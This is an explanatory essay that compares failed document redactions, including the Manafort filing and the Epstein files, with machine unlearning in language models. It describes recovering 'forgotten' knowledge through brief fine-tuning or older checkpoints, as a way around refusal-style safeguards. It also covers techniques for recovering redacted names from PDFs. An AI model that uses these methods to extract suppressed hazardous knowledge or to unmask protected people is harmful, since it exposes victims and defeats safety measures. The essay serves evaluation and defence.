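# What failed document redactions teach about claims that AI models have forgotten information

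## Redaction, unlearning, and the difference between hiding and removing

Redaction means taking selected content out of a document before others receive it. Lawyers redact court filings, and governments redact the records they release. Machine unlearning is a newer practice with a similar purpose. A developer changes a trained AI model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge, or no longer reflects some chosen part of its training data. Both practices can hide information without removing it. A black bar can cover words that remain in the file, and a language model can stop giving an answer that someone could still recover from its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine the model's output.

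In January 2019 lawyers for Paul Manafort, the former chairman of Donald Trump's presidential campaign, filed a PDF with black bars across several passages. *Manafort Lawyers Accidentally Reveal Trump's Campaign Chair Shared Polling Data* (Fleishman, 2019) explained that the bars covered the text without removing it, so anyone could copy the words underneath and paste them elsewhere. Jon Swaine, a Guardian reporter, discovered the fault by doing this, according to CJR's *Thank you to everyone who can't redact documents properly* (2019). The page looked properly redacted on screen and would have looked the same on paper. The Daily Dot reported that some of the US Justice Department's Epstein files later had the same fault.

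Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, produced something similar in a model. They started with a version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, that had learned facts about 200 invented authors, and applied several unlearning methods to make it forget ten of them. Their test questions gave details such as an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. With enough unlearning, the model stopped producing the names. Then they fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, for at most 47 steps on a small set of questions in the same form about other authors. The forgotten names came back, and for one of the unlearning methods they came back completely.

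Yoon and colleagues tested whether the model could have learned the names from the new questions by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never trained on the ten authors. That model produced none of the names at any step they measured, so whatever brought the names back in the first model was already in its weights.

### What a PDF stores and what a model stores

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, with an index giving each one's position in the file. Some objects hold the drawing instructions for a page: choose this font, move to this point, show these characters, fill this rectangle with black. Others hold fonts, which include the drawn shape of each character (its glyph) and its width. Others hold metadata such as the title, author and date of the last change. Many programs save an edit by adding new objects to the end of the file, which leaves the earlier revision in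 place.

A PDF viewer follows the drawing instructions in order. If the rectangle comes after the text, it covers the text on the screen, but the instruction that draws the text is still in the file, where other programs can read it. White lettering fails for the same reason, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Best Practices*, tells filers to use neither. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia describes a more drastic method, in which the filer replaces the sensitive words, pastes the remaining text into a plain text editor, and makes a new PDF from that. This removes most of the formatting and everything the filer cannot see.

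A language model is a very large set of weights arranged in layers, with no index of this kind. When text goes in, each layer combines its weights with the numbers it receives and passes a new list of numbers to the next layer. These lists are the model's internal states, also called activations or representations. The last layer turns them into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. During training, an optimiser makes small changes to the weights so that the words that came next in the training text become more probable. Training the model on one sentence about one author slightly shifts a great many weights, which it also uses to produce sentences about everything else.

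Nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights and delete it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes individual facts as entangled with other things the model has learned, so trying to remove one can damage unrelated knowledge.

### How developers make a model forget

Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, whose effect should stay. The usual standard is a reference model retrained in the same way but without the forget set. Liu (2024) writes in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that the unlearned model should be equivalent to this reference model, or at least behave like it. Retraining is also the most direct way to unlearn. Like the Georgia court's fresh PDF, the retrained model is a new object built only from permitted material. Retraining a large language model usually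 costs far too much, so most methods adjust the trained model instead.

The simplest adjustment is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set by raising the loss instead of lowering it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text, so it has no upper limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the push on the weights need not weaken once the model has stopped predicting the unwanted answer. The weights keep moving, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject. Developers often add a second term that rewards good performance on the retain set, which helps somewhat.

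Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization (NPO) as a fix for gradient ascent. It adapts preference training, in which a developer gives the model pairs of answers and trains it towards the better one. NPO uses only the worse answers, which come from the forget set. Let r be the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning began. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. For each answer, the resulting update is the gradient ascent update multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r is 1 and the factor is 1. With β set to 1, an answer that has become a hundred times less probable gets a factor of about 0.02, so training on that example nearly stops. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. On a benchmark of invented authors, NPO gave reasonable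 results when forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

The formula measures only how probable an answer is, so a model that makes the answer improbable enough meets NPO's objective regardless of what remains in its weights. NPO may not even suppress the answer well, because lowering the probability of one wording raises the probability of others. Shankar and colleagues describe a "squeezing effect" in which the probability shifts to paraphrases with the same meaning.

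A third family of methods changes the model's internal states. The best-known example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). When the input is text from the forget set, training pushes the internal states towards a random target. On harmless text, a second training term keeps the model close to its original behaviour. The later layers receive scrambled input whenever the unwanted subject comes up, which leaves them little to build an answer from. This goes deeper than changing the output probabilities, but the model may still keep the knowledge and lose only its usual way of retrieving it.

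### Three benchmarks

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark based on 200 invented authors. The researchers had GPT-4 write 20 question-answer pairs about each author, then fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data, and the retrained reference model takes little compute to produce.

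One of TOFU's measures, the truth ratio, divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded correct answer, adjusted for length. It can detect when a model no longer repeats the trained answer but still assigns a higher probability to the correct answer than to wrong ones. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model with the reference model. Maini and colleagues tried four unlearning methods and found none effective. The control that makes TOFU useful also makes it an easy test in one respect, because each fact entered the model late, from a small and tidy dataset.

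MUSE, the Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, uses real text, with one part drawn from the Harry Potter books and the other from BBC News articles. According to *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), it assesses six properties that a developer would want in an unlearned model. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes measures of whether the model reproduces the text word for word, whether it can answer questions about the content, and how well it performs on retained material. The first two results can differ, since a model that cannot recite a chapter may still describe the plot accurately.

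WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark*, which also introduced RMU, reports 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026) lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. It also notes that WMDP, unlike TOFU, needs no special fine-tuning, because ordinary models already have much of the knowledge. Each question has four choices, so guessing scores 25%. A good result is a score near 25% on WMDP with little loss on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

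That score is hard to interpret because many of the benchmark's questions appear to test material that isn't in the texts supplied as its forget set. *SHRED* (2026) reports a search of those texts for keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword turned up for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A method could therefore make a model fully unlearn the supplied texts and still leave it able to answer a good share of the test from other sources.

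### Suppression and removal

From here on, suppression means that the model does not output the information, whether or not it is still stored, and removal means that the information is no longer in the model's weights. The Manafort filing suppressed its covered text for readers who only looked at the page. Yoon and colleagues' model had suppressed the ten authors' names.

Shankar and colleagues put a middle level between suppression and removal, where the internal states carry the information more weakly and someone might still recover part of it. They find that none of the method families in their survey reaches the far end of this scale, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. Some evidence suggests that suppression can become removal with enough training. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), networks relearned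 most levels of a suppressed grammar much faster than new networks learned them, but longer fine-tuning eliminated this advantage.

Whether a developer needs to hide information or remove it depends on why someone wanted it forgotten. Privacy was the first reason. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, though Liu notes that its drafters were not thinking of machine learning. A search engine can drop a link to a page about a private person from its index, but a model trained on that page has no comparably easy way to remove the information. If the person objects to a company still holding the data, merely stopping the model from revealing it does not obviously resolve the objection.

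Copyright complaints are often about a model's output, such as when it recites a song or a book. Shankar and colleagues think suppression can be enough in these cases under ordinary conditions, because anyone trying to demonstrate the copying usually has access only to the model's answers. Suppression would not satisfy a rights holder who objects to the training itself.

The safety argument for unlearning depends most on removal. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers find prompts that get around the refusals. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is a better safeguard because a model without the knowledge can't reveal it, even when an attacker defeats its refusals. This is a good argument for removal but not for suppression, which may be one more barrier for the attacker to get around. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues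 (2024) also stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. For example, a model retrained without certain data may still infer something very similar from the rest.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Someone checking a redacted PDF can list every object in the file, decode each one and search it for the covered words. The search may be tedious, but it is finite, so the checker can establish whether the text itself is still there. Clues may still survive in what remains visible, such as the width of a gap.

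A redactor can point to a line on a page, but it is hard to specify what a model should forget, even before anyone checks whether it has forgotten. Liu's example is the fact that Joe Biden was US president, which appears in news articles, books, casual messages and many other texts, with no agreed boundary around what follows from it. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied the narrower request that a model stop reproducing a particular song or book. Even then, the person asking may not know which documents, quotations and near-copies, among trillions of words and word pieces, support the behaviour. When the researchers chose the data to be forgotten by matching words and exact phrases, suppression was often weak. When they chose it with the evaluation in mind, the model almost completely stopped reproducing the requested passages, but it got worse on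 material nobody had asked it to forget.

A tester cannot check a model's weights after unlearning the way one checks the objects in a redacted file. Anyone who has the model can read every weight, but no single weight is the fact in question. Testers have to work indirectly, by asking questions, examining internal states or training the model further. If one of these methods brings the knowledge back, and the test did not supply it, the knowledge was still there. If none does, the tester has learned only that those attempts failed, and another might succeed.

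## Text, metadata and copies left in redacted files

A search of a redacted PDF is finite, but the searcher has to know where to look. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao and Lauradoux, 2021) reproduces a list from the US National Security Agency (NSA) of eleven kinds of hidden data that a PDF can hold. They include metadata, attached files, hidden layers, comments, leftovers from earlier edits, covered text (text hidden by a black box but still in the file), and objects that nothing else in the file refers to. The redactor also has to consider every other file in the same release, since any of them may contain the same words.

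The US Justice Department ran into most of these problems when it published its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting federal trial. The Epstein Files Transparency Act, which President Trump signed in 2025, required the department to release its files and keep redactions to a minimum. The department published a first batch on 19 December 2025 and a much larger one, of more than 3 million pages, on 30 January 2026.

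### Covered text, and the wrong files

Within a week of the December release, people online were copying the text under the black boxes in some Epstein documents and pasting it into a word processor. Staff at one newspaper tried this and found it easy, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*. One document they named was a government exhibit from a civil case the US Virgin Islands brought against the executors of Epstein's estate.

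In *A case study in PDF forensics*, Peter Wyatt (2025) of the PDF Association, an industry body for the file format, examined the first seven datasets in the December release. These datasets held 4,085 PDFs and 9,659 pages. Some checks covered every file, but the closest ones covered only a small random sample. In that sample, Wyatt found no recoverable text under the boxes. The department had turned the pages into images and blackened the pixels themselves, so the boxes were part of the images. In the file behind one widely used news picture, the only text a reader could copy was the number stamped on each page and some garbled output from optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts images of words into text.

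The press reports and the forensic study seem to contradict each other because they were about different files. Every page released under the Act has a number beginning with EFTA, so readers can easily tell whether a document belongs to the release. Wyatt checked a few of the stories and found that the copyable text came from older court exhibits, one from the Virgin Islands case and another from a suit against JPMorgan Chase. The department had published both before, and neither was in the seven datasets. The picture the Guardian used with its story did come from the December files, and its redactions were sound.

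So some redactions had failed, and the department was responsible for them, but the reports blamed the wrong release. An official who believed the reports might have replaced the December process, which worked, and left the faulty exhibits online.

Wyatt's small sample can miss unusual files, as Wyatt acknowledges, and the study took only a cursory look at a further 10,593 PDFs that the department added a few days later. The January files came out after the study ended. Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) report in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that reporters going through them found some redactions where double-clicking revealed the text underneath. They don't identify the documents, so it is hard to repeat the check that was done on the December stories or to find the cause. One possible cause is that someone ran OCR on the pages before blackening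 the images, which would leave the words in the invisible text that OCR added.

### Metadata and earlier revisions

The December files did contain some leftovers, though much less sensitive ones. Wyatt first ran two common utilities that list a PDF's properties, and neither found any metadata. But their results differed widely on which version of the PDF format each file used, which should have been easier to determine. One utility counted 3,875 files as version 1.5, and the other counted 267.

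The counts differed because the files had been saved incrementally, with each edit added to the end of the file. The first PDF in the release had two such updates. One raised the version number to 1.5, and the next stamped the identifying number on the page. The utility with the lower count ignored the version update and reported the version given at the start of the file.

Wyatt then opened the first update and found a metadata record in it after all. It gave the creation date and named the software the department had used, OmniPage CSDK 21.1 and a program called Processing-CLI. PDF software finds such a record by following a reference from the end of the file, but the last update had no such reference, which left the record orphaned in the file. The record was also inside a compressed block, where a plain text search would have missed it. The other files Wyatt picked at random for this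 check had the same orphaned record.

Knowing which program the department used does little harm, but the same fault can expose more. People on internet forums recommend a free tool called ExifTool for cleaning PDFs, but Adhatarao and Lauradoux found that it removes only the reference to the metadata and leaves the metadata itself in the file. They had 1,237 PDFs that had apparently been cleaned this way, and they recovered the metadata from all of them with an ordinary text search.

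Revision histories in other file formats have caused worse embarrassment. In February 2003 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's security and intelligence organisations as a Microsoft Word file. The file still contained its revision log, which the researcher Richard M. Smith used to identify the authors and their government positions.

The orphaned record is perhaps the document failure most like what can go wrong in unlearning. Removing the reference to a record hides it from any program that finds information by following references, but leaves the record in the file. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states, may likewise disrupt only the usual route to some knowledge. In both cases, a test that uses only the usual route won't find the information that remains.

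### Cropped pages and encoded attachments

A PDF page has a setting called the CropBox, which tells the viewer how much of the page to display. Cropping a page this way hides whatever is outside the boundary but doesn't delete it. In 2018 the news site The Intercept published the minutes of a 2008 meeting at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and used this setting to hide part of one page. More than eight years later, a group that studies the documents leaked by Edward Snowden undid the crop with common PDF tools. The hidden part included the names of intelligence staff, which the group blacked out in the copy it posted in Libroot's *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (2026). A program that looks for text under black boxes would have missed the hidden text, because no box covered it.

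Encoded attachments are harder to spot, because the information is in plain view but looks like gibberish. Email was designed to carry text, so a mail program has to convert an attached file into text before sending it. The usual scheme, base64, turns every three bytes into four characters from a set of 64 letters, digits and symbols. The resulting text contains the whole file, and anyone can convert it back.

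One partially redacted email in the January Epstein release included 76 pages of encoded text. The NeoSmart technology blog post *Recreating uncensored Epstein PDFs from raw encoded attachments* identified them as a complete PDF, an invitation to a benefit. Whoever redacted the email presumably saw pages of meaningless characters and left them alone. Searching those pages for a person's name would not have helped, because a name in the attachment does not appear as readable text once the file is encoded.

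Recovering the attachment took some work because the pages were images, and every OCR program NeoSmart tried misread them, adding characters in some places and dropping them in others. The typeface was Courier New, in which the numeral 1 and the lowercase letter l are nearly identical at small sizes. Parts of the attached PDF were also compressed, so NeoSmart could not correct mistakes there by checking which reading made sense.

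A follow-up, NeoSmart's *EFTA00400459 has been cracked, DBC12.pdf liberated*, reported success three days later. The blogger had typed out some lines by hand and used them to train a small neural network to recognise the characters. It soon got nearly everything right except the 1s and l's. Some of the remaining errors were the blogger's own typing mistakes. The blogger found these only because the department had released a second copy of the same encoded attachment in another email, where the two characters looked slightly different. After the blogger corrected the mistakes, the PDF opened, and its contents were unremarkable.

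The redaction was no better because the invitation turned out to be dull, since nobody who left those pages in could have known from looking at them what they held. The poor image quality delayed the recovery, but one determined person overcame it in a few days.

### Copies with different redactions

The second copy of the email helped someone read an attachment that the department had overlooked. In other cases, duplicates revealed information that the department had redacted correctly. Sisak and colleagues describe reporters finding multiple names blacked out in one version of a file and exposed in another. Fowler and Diaz (2026), in *Powerful people, random redactions*, found six copies of one Justice Department slideshow, each with different information blocked out.

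If six people each redact a copy of the same document, anyone who compares the copies can read everything except what all six hid. Another copy can therefore reduce the protection but never increase it, however carefully someone redacts it.

Another copy of a document can reveal redacted text even when the redactions in each copy work. Libroot compared a leaked NSA document that Der Spiegel published in January 2015 with the version a German journalist showed at a conference that July. A passage that the magazine had fully redacted was legible on the conference slide. Libroot is unsure whether to call this a failure, since the journalists may simply have disagreed about what needed hiding. Either way, the magazine's redaction no longer kept the passage secret.

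The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026), dated 4 January, calls the proper protection of victim information "of paramount importance", and the department said 500 reviewers were working on the files. Still, one of Epstein's accusers described lists of 50 names with only one redacted, in an NPR interview carried by WYSU (2026). Lawyers for the victims told a judge that thousands of failures to redact names and other identifying details had upended the lives of nearly 100 people.

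Officials gave two error rates that differed by a factor of 100. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche put the rate at ".001 percent of all the materials", which would be about 35 of the 3.5 million pages he said the department had released. A department spokesperson told Fowler and Diaz that reviewers had so far found exposed victim information on 0.1% of pages, or more than 3,000 pages. By then the department had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. Some of these may have been harmless, because the department took down anything a victim flagged and evaluated it afterwards, but the number withdrawn is hard to reconcile with Blanche's figure.

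Even an accurate error rate per page would be a poor guide to how well the department had protected any one person. Suppose a name appears in n places and a reviewer misses each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the name is exposed somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1%, a name that appears once is almost certainly safe, but one that appears 100 times has about a 10% chance of exposure, and one that appears 1,000 times has a 63% chance. Real mistakes cluster, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a low error rate gives the least protection to the people named most often.

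A publisher can't fully reverse the mistake either, because withdrawing a page from a website doesn't remove the copies that people have already downloaded. The judge cancelled a planned hearing after one of the victims' lawyers reported progress in fixing the files, but the same lawyer, as Newsday reported, called the harm to some of the women "permanent and irreparable".

### How often redactions fail

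In May 2011, Timothy B. Lee published a study of redaction failures in PACER, the online system through which the public can read US federal court records. He described it in Freedom to Tinker's *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011). The security writer Bruce Schneier had long since stopped blogging about redaction failures because there were so many, but in *Analysis of Redaction Failures* (2011) he called Lee's study the first analysis of them he had seen.

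Lee wrote software to search a collection of 1.8 million PACER documents for the black rectangles that people draw over text. About 2,000 had them. The software picked out a few hundred that seemed to have text underneath, and Lee confirmed by hand that the redactions had failed in 194. About 130 of these came from commercial litigation and exposed things like sales figures. Others exposed medical information, or the names of witnesses and jurors.

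The 194 documents with failed redactions were about one in 9,000 of all the documents, but nearly one in ten of those with redaction rectangles. The second figure is the relevant one for a lawyer about to draw a black box over a client's secrets. Another 3,500 or so documents had strings of X's in place of the sensitive words, a method that leaves nothing underneath. Counting those as redacted documents too lowers the failure rate to about 3.5%.

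The collection was not a random sample, and Lee was cautious about extending the result to all of PACER, which then held about 500 million documents. He estimated that thousands of them, and probably tens of thousands, contained failed redactions. The software could not detect failures in scanned documents, so it may have missed some in his collection.

foimonkey's *Detecting failed black box redaction in PDFs*, a more recent but undated post by a blogger concerned with freedom of information releases, reports hidden text behind black boxes in 2.9% of 60,000 PDFs. That is about 270 times Lee's figure, with both calculated as a share of all files, including any with no redactions. foimonkey's files came from "various sources", which the post does not list. If many were answers to information requests, where redaction is routine, that could account for much of the difference. The result is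 good evidence that the fault is still common, but it can't be used as a general rate.

Adhatarao and Lauradoux examined the metadata of 39,664 PDFs from the websites of 75 security agencies in 47 countries. Only 4% of the documents gave the author's name in the text, but 33% had a person's name in the metadata, and 76% had metadata identifying the software that produced the file. By comparing one employee's documents, the researchers found that this person had used the same 2007 version of Word from 2014 to 2019. That would be useful to an attacker, since old software often has known weaknesses.

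The researchers judged that someone had tried to clean 24% of the files, and that 65% of those still contained sensitive information. That 65% combines two groups. The first is the 1,237 files cleaned with ExifTool, about 13% of those someone had tried to clean, from which all the metadata could be recovered. The second is four times as large and consists of files produced without metadata, where other objects in the file still held details such as the name of the author's software. None of the collection's 82 PDFs from the NSA, whose guidance the researchers recommend, reached the highest of the study's four levels of cleaning.

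### What a check has to cover

The usual advice to redactors is to check their work by copying the blacked-out area and pasting it somewhere else. Lee thought this would catch most failures but not all, and recommended removing the rectangles and looking underneath as a stricter test. foimonkey's program automates a similar check. It finds the dark boxes, reads the words that the file places inside them, runs OCR on the same area of the displayed page, and flags the file if it contains words there that OCR doesn't detect. To prevent such failures, the NSA guidance tells staff to delete sensitive material from a copy of the original, and suggests moving the contents into a blank document one section at a time, reviewing each on the way.

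These procedures all work on one file at a time, so none would have caught the slideshow with six sets of redactions. To catch such errors, someone has to decode any attachments, then search everything being released for each protected name and compare documents that are nearly the same.

Users may have access to more than one set of a language model's weights. Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment, and sometimes publish several versions of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, inspect and change. If a developer makes the newest version forget something but an older version is still available, a user can query the older one for it. No test of the new version will reveal this. The developer can take the old version down, but other people may have kept copies, as they have with the Epstein files.

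Duplicates cause trouble in training data too, as the work of Jha and colleagues on songs and books suggested. The error rate for an often-repeated name helps explain why, since a method that deals with almost every copy can still leave enough for the model to learn the fact.

A report that a model has failed to forget something needs the same scrutiny that Wyatt gave to the copy-and-paste stories. The tester should first establish that the model is the one the developer made the claim about, and not an earlier checkpoint or somebody else's modified copy. If the model had web search, the answer may have come from there. The answer may also have come from the test itself. Yoon and colleagues ruled this out for their test by repeating it on a model that had never seen the ten invented authors.

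## Working out removed words from fonts and spacing

A redaction tool can delete every letter of a name from a PDF and still leave enough evidence for someone to work out the name. Only some names would fit the gap. The positions of the letters beside the gap may vary slightly depending on what was removed, and the font data in the file may include characters that no longer appear on any page.

The simplest version of this needs only a printed page. In 2004 David Naccache, a cryptographer, and Claire Whelan, a student, tried it on a memo to President George W. Bush that the government had declassified that April. One sentence mentioned something an operative had told a foreign service, but the service's nationality was blacked out. According to American City & County's *Researchers Develop Computer Techniques To Bring Blacked-Out Words To Light*, one program corrected a slight tilt from the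 copying machine, and another identified the font as Arial. Naccache and Whelan then measured the blacked-out area and had a computer search for words within three pixels of its length. It found 1,530, which they cut to seven by considering the context. According to Markoff (2004), in *Illuminating Blacked-Out Words*, they chose "Egyptian" and rejected "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because those countries were less likely to have had the information. The word before the gap was "an", which also counts against "Ukrainian" and "Ugandan" because both take "a".

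### Letter widths

In a monospaced font such as Courier every character has the same width, but in most fonts an m takes up more room than an i. The font file gives each glyph a width, and a PDF viewer normally starts each letter where the previous one ends. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2023), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, list the widths for the version of Times New Roman that Microsoft Word uses. The letters i and t are 569 units wide, r is 683, a is 909, n is 1,024 and m is 1,593. The width of "martian" is therefore:

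1,593 + 909 + 683 + 569 + 569 + 909 + 1,024 = 6,256 units

The words "templar" and "mineral" are also 6,256 units wide, while "cat" is only 2,387. In 12-point type, the longer words would leave a gap of about half an inch and "cat" about a fifth of an inch. Someone who finds a gap of 6,256 units can rule out "cat" but can't choose among the other three. Their anagrams "tamarin", "trample" and "railmen" would also fit.

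Most redaction tools preserve this gap exactly. If a tool only deleted a word, the rest of the line would shift left, so the tool adds an instruction to skip the same distance. The file therefore records the gap's width much more precisely than Naccache and Whelan could measure it from a photocopy. Numbers are safer than words because digits share one width in nearly all fonts, so the gap shows only how many are missing.

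### How Word's corrections preserve traces of deleted letters

Width alone can't distinguish "martian" from "templar", but a PDF made with Word's "Save as PDF" command may contain another clue. Word uses its own letter widths to lay out a page on the screen. These differ slightly from the widths in the PDF's font, so Word makes small corrections when it exports the file.

Word works along each line from left to right, adding up the differences. Once the running total passes three units in either direction, it shifts a letter to compensate and starts a new total. These units are thousandths of the font size, so at 12 points each is 1/6,000 of an inch, and the shifts are too small to notice by eye.

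Suppose two candidates for a missing word have the same width, but one brings the running total to 2 and the other leaves it at 0. The next visible letter adds 2. With the first candidate, the total reaches 4 and Word makes a correction at that letter, but with the second it is only 2, so the first correction comes later in the line. If someone redacts the PDF after exporting it from Word, the letters to the right of the gap keep the positions that Word calculated with the missing word in place.

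The order of the letters also affects where the total passes the limit, so even anagrams such as "martian" and "tamarin" can leave different traces.

Bland and colleagues spent several months reconstructing Word's procedure, which has one form in the 2007 to 2016 versions and another from 2019 on. They then built Edact-Ray, a program that takes a list of candidate words and works out where the remaining letters would be for each one. It discards a candidate if any of those positions differ from the file. The program also allows for edits to the original document, which can restart the running total. It made 80,000 guesses a second on an ordinary laptop, so it could try all 151,671 surnames in a US Census list in about two seconds.

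### Counting the leak in bits

One bit of leaked information halves the number of equally likely candidates. Three bits would reduce eight candidates to one, and 17.2 bits would do the same for the Census list if every surname on it were equally common. But some surnames are much more common than others, which makes guessing easier. Entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, accounts for this with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of people with each surname. Bland and colleagues used voter registration records from three US states to estimate the entropy of surnames at 13.1 bits, about the same as choosing among 8,800 equally likely names.

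To measure the leak, they simulated redactions of surnames in text from New York Times articles. They put each surname in the same place, applied the rules of a particular font and export method, deleted the name, and recorded the remaining positions. If many surnames produce the same result, the positions reveal little. If nearly every surname produces a different result, they reveal nearly everything. These are the results for surnames in 10-point type, with the last column working out how many equally likely names would leave a guesser just as uncertain:

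| Font and export method | Bits leaked, of 13.1 | Correct guesses | Equally likely names left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 2.7 | not given | about 1,400 |
| Times New Roman, no corrections | 7.8 | 28% | about 39 |
| Times New Roman, Word 2007–2016 | 10.8 | 59% | about 5 |
| Calibri, no corrections | 11.4 | 66% | about 3 |
| Calibri, Word 2007–2016 | 12.2 | 81% | about 2 |

A gap in Courier reveals only the number of letters. Calibri, for many years the default font in Microsoft Office, reveals the most because its letters have the greatest variety of widths. Times New Roman has less variety than it seems to. All the letter widths that Bland and colleagues list for it are within five units of a multiple of 114, so many different words have nearly the same total width. Markoff reports that the US State Department told its staff to switch from Courier to Times New Roman in January 2004, a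 few months before Naccache and Whelan presented their work.

The 81% figure is for a guesser who always picks the most common surname that fits. If every surname on the list is equally likely, the success rate in the same font falls to 33%. A person with a rare surname therefore has some protection against a stranger guessing from national statistics, but much less against a colleague with a staff list. Bland and colleagues point out that 13 bits of information is enough to identify one person among about 8,000.

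First names add uncertainty. For a full name in Calibri, Word's character positions leaked 15.9 of 19.6 bits of information, and the best guess was right 38% of the time. Country names are much easier to guess because there are few of them. Even in Times New Roman with no corrections, the best guess was right 92% of the time.

### Redaction tools and real documents

Bland and colleagues tested 11 redaction tools found through Google searches. Two of them, PDFzorro and PDFescape Online, covered the text but left it where anyone could copy it, a fault their developers have since fixed. PdfElement, PDF Studio, Foxit and Nitro deleted the words but preserved the width of the gap and the spacing corrections around it. Opentext Brava and iText's PDFSweep disturbed the corrections but kept the width, and Brava also revealed the number of letters by replacing each one with a space.

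Every tool in the survey left some information about the width of the removed text. Rapid Redact and redactpdf.com converted the page to an image, which preserved an approximate width. Adobe Acrobat seemed to do the same, although Adobe told the researchers that it doesn't. One of Acrobat's save options kept both the exact width and the corrections.

The researchers then looked at published documents and found 6,541 covered names in 710 files from a collection of about ten million US court records. They also chose 778 redactions in government releases where a tool had deleted the text and the surrounding letters matched Word's procedure exactly. Nearly all of the deleted text was people's names, and the rest was nationalities.

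Only three of the 711 redactions in files released under the US Freedom of Information Act produced a single matching name, far below 81%. The median number of possible names was 494 and the average was 2,435. None of the 58 redactions from inspectors general, who investigate government agencies, had a unique match. Nationalities were easier to identify because the list of candidates had only 509 entries, and five of the nine had a unique match.

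When Bland and colleagues say they deredacted 348 names in these reports and releases, they mean that the program found at least one candidate for each. They warn that the method can rule out words but cannot read the missing one. The truth ratio, which the TOFU benchmark uses to test language models, has the same limitation because someone has to know the right answer first.

The program can also produce a convincing list that doesn't include the true name. It found no match for about 55% of the redactions in government reports, often because the name was written in a form missing from its dictionary. In court records, where the researchers could read the covered names, only 28% were in a form that the dictionary contained. At that rate, the program should have found no match for about 72% of the redactions in the reports. The researchers therefore estimated that in about 17% of cases it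 had returned matches even though the true name was not in the dictionary, which would mean that more than a third of its lists lacked the true name. The estimate assumes that names appear in the same forms in government reports and court records, which may not be true.

Bland and colleagues took covered names from the court records, deleted them properly, and ran the program on what remained. When the true name was in the dictionary, it was among the candidates every time. They describe two of the candidate lists in detail, one with 24 names and the other with 210. The true name was not the most common name on either list, so the guessing strategy behind the 81% figure would have failed both times.

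Some redactions can't be worked out from fonts and spacing. In a sample of 100, 52 were personal names, but 26 were phrases too long to attack and 17 were numbers. The number of possible phrases grows very quickly with length, and a great many fit any one gap. Bland and colleagues expected language models to make longer redactions more vulnerable, because a model can suggest which phrases are plausible in context.

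### Characters left behind in the font data

A PDF often includes a copy of a font containing only the characters the document uses. It may also include a font map, a table that links the codes in the file to ordinary letters so that people can search and copy the text. Deleting a word from the page doesn't necessarily remove its letters from the font or the map.

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *An Examination of the Redaction Functionality of Adobe Acrobat Pro DC 2017* (2018), testers made a short document containing a password, converted it to PDF in five ways, and used Acrobat to redact the last two lines. Acrobat removed the text itself from all five files. But in the files made with CutePDF and LibreOffice, the font map still listed the characters in the order they first appeared in the document, and the testers used it to recover the whole password.

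For the line "The code is 7#K9", a map that lists each character once, in order of first appearance, would contain the letters of "The", a space, then c, o, d, i, s, 7, #, K and 9. Ordinary words soon become unreadable because the map omits repeated letters, but the password survives intact because none of its characters appeared earlier. The Australian testers thought the risk was greatest for this kind of text, for very short documents, and for passages where a font appears for the first time. Acrobat's separate function for removing hidden information left the map unchanged.

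The files made with Word passed because Word used a standard table of characters, so there was no custom map for Acrobat to miss. Files made with Adobe software also passed, either because they used a standard table for nearly everything or because their map followed the fixed order of Unicode, the international system for numbering characters. The centre advised organisations to check that a PDF came from Word or Adobe software before redacting it.

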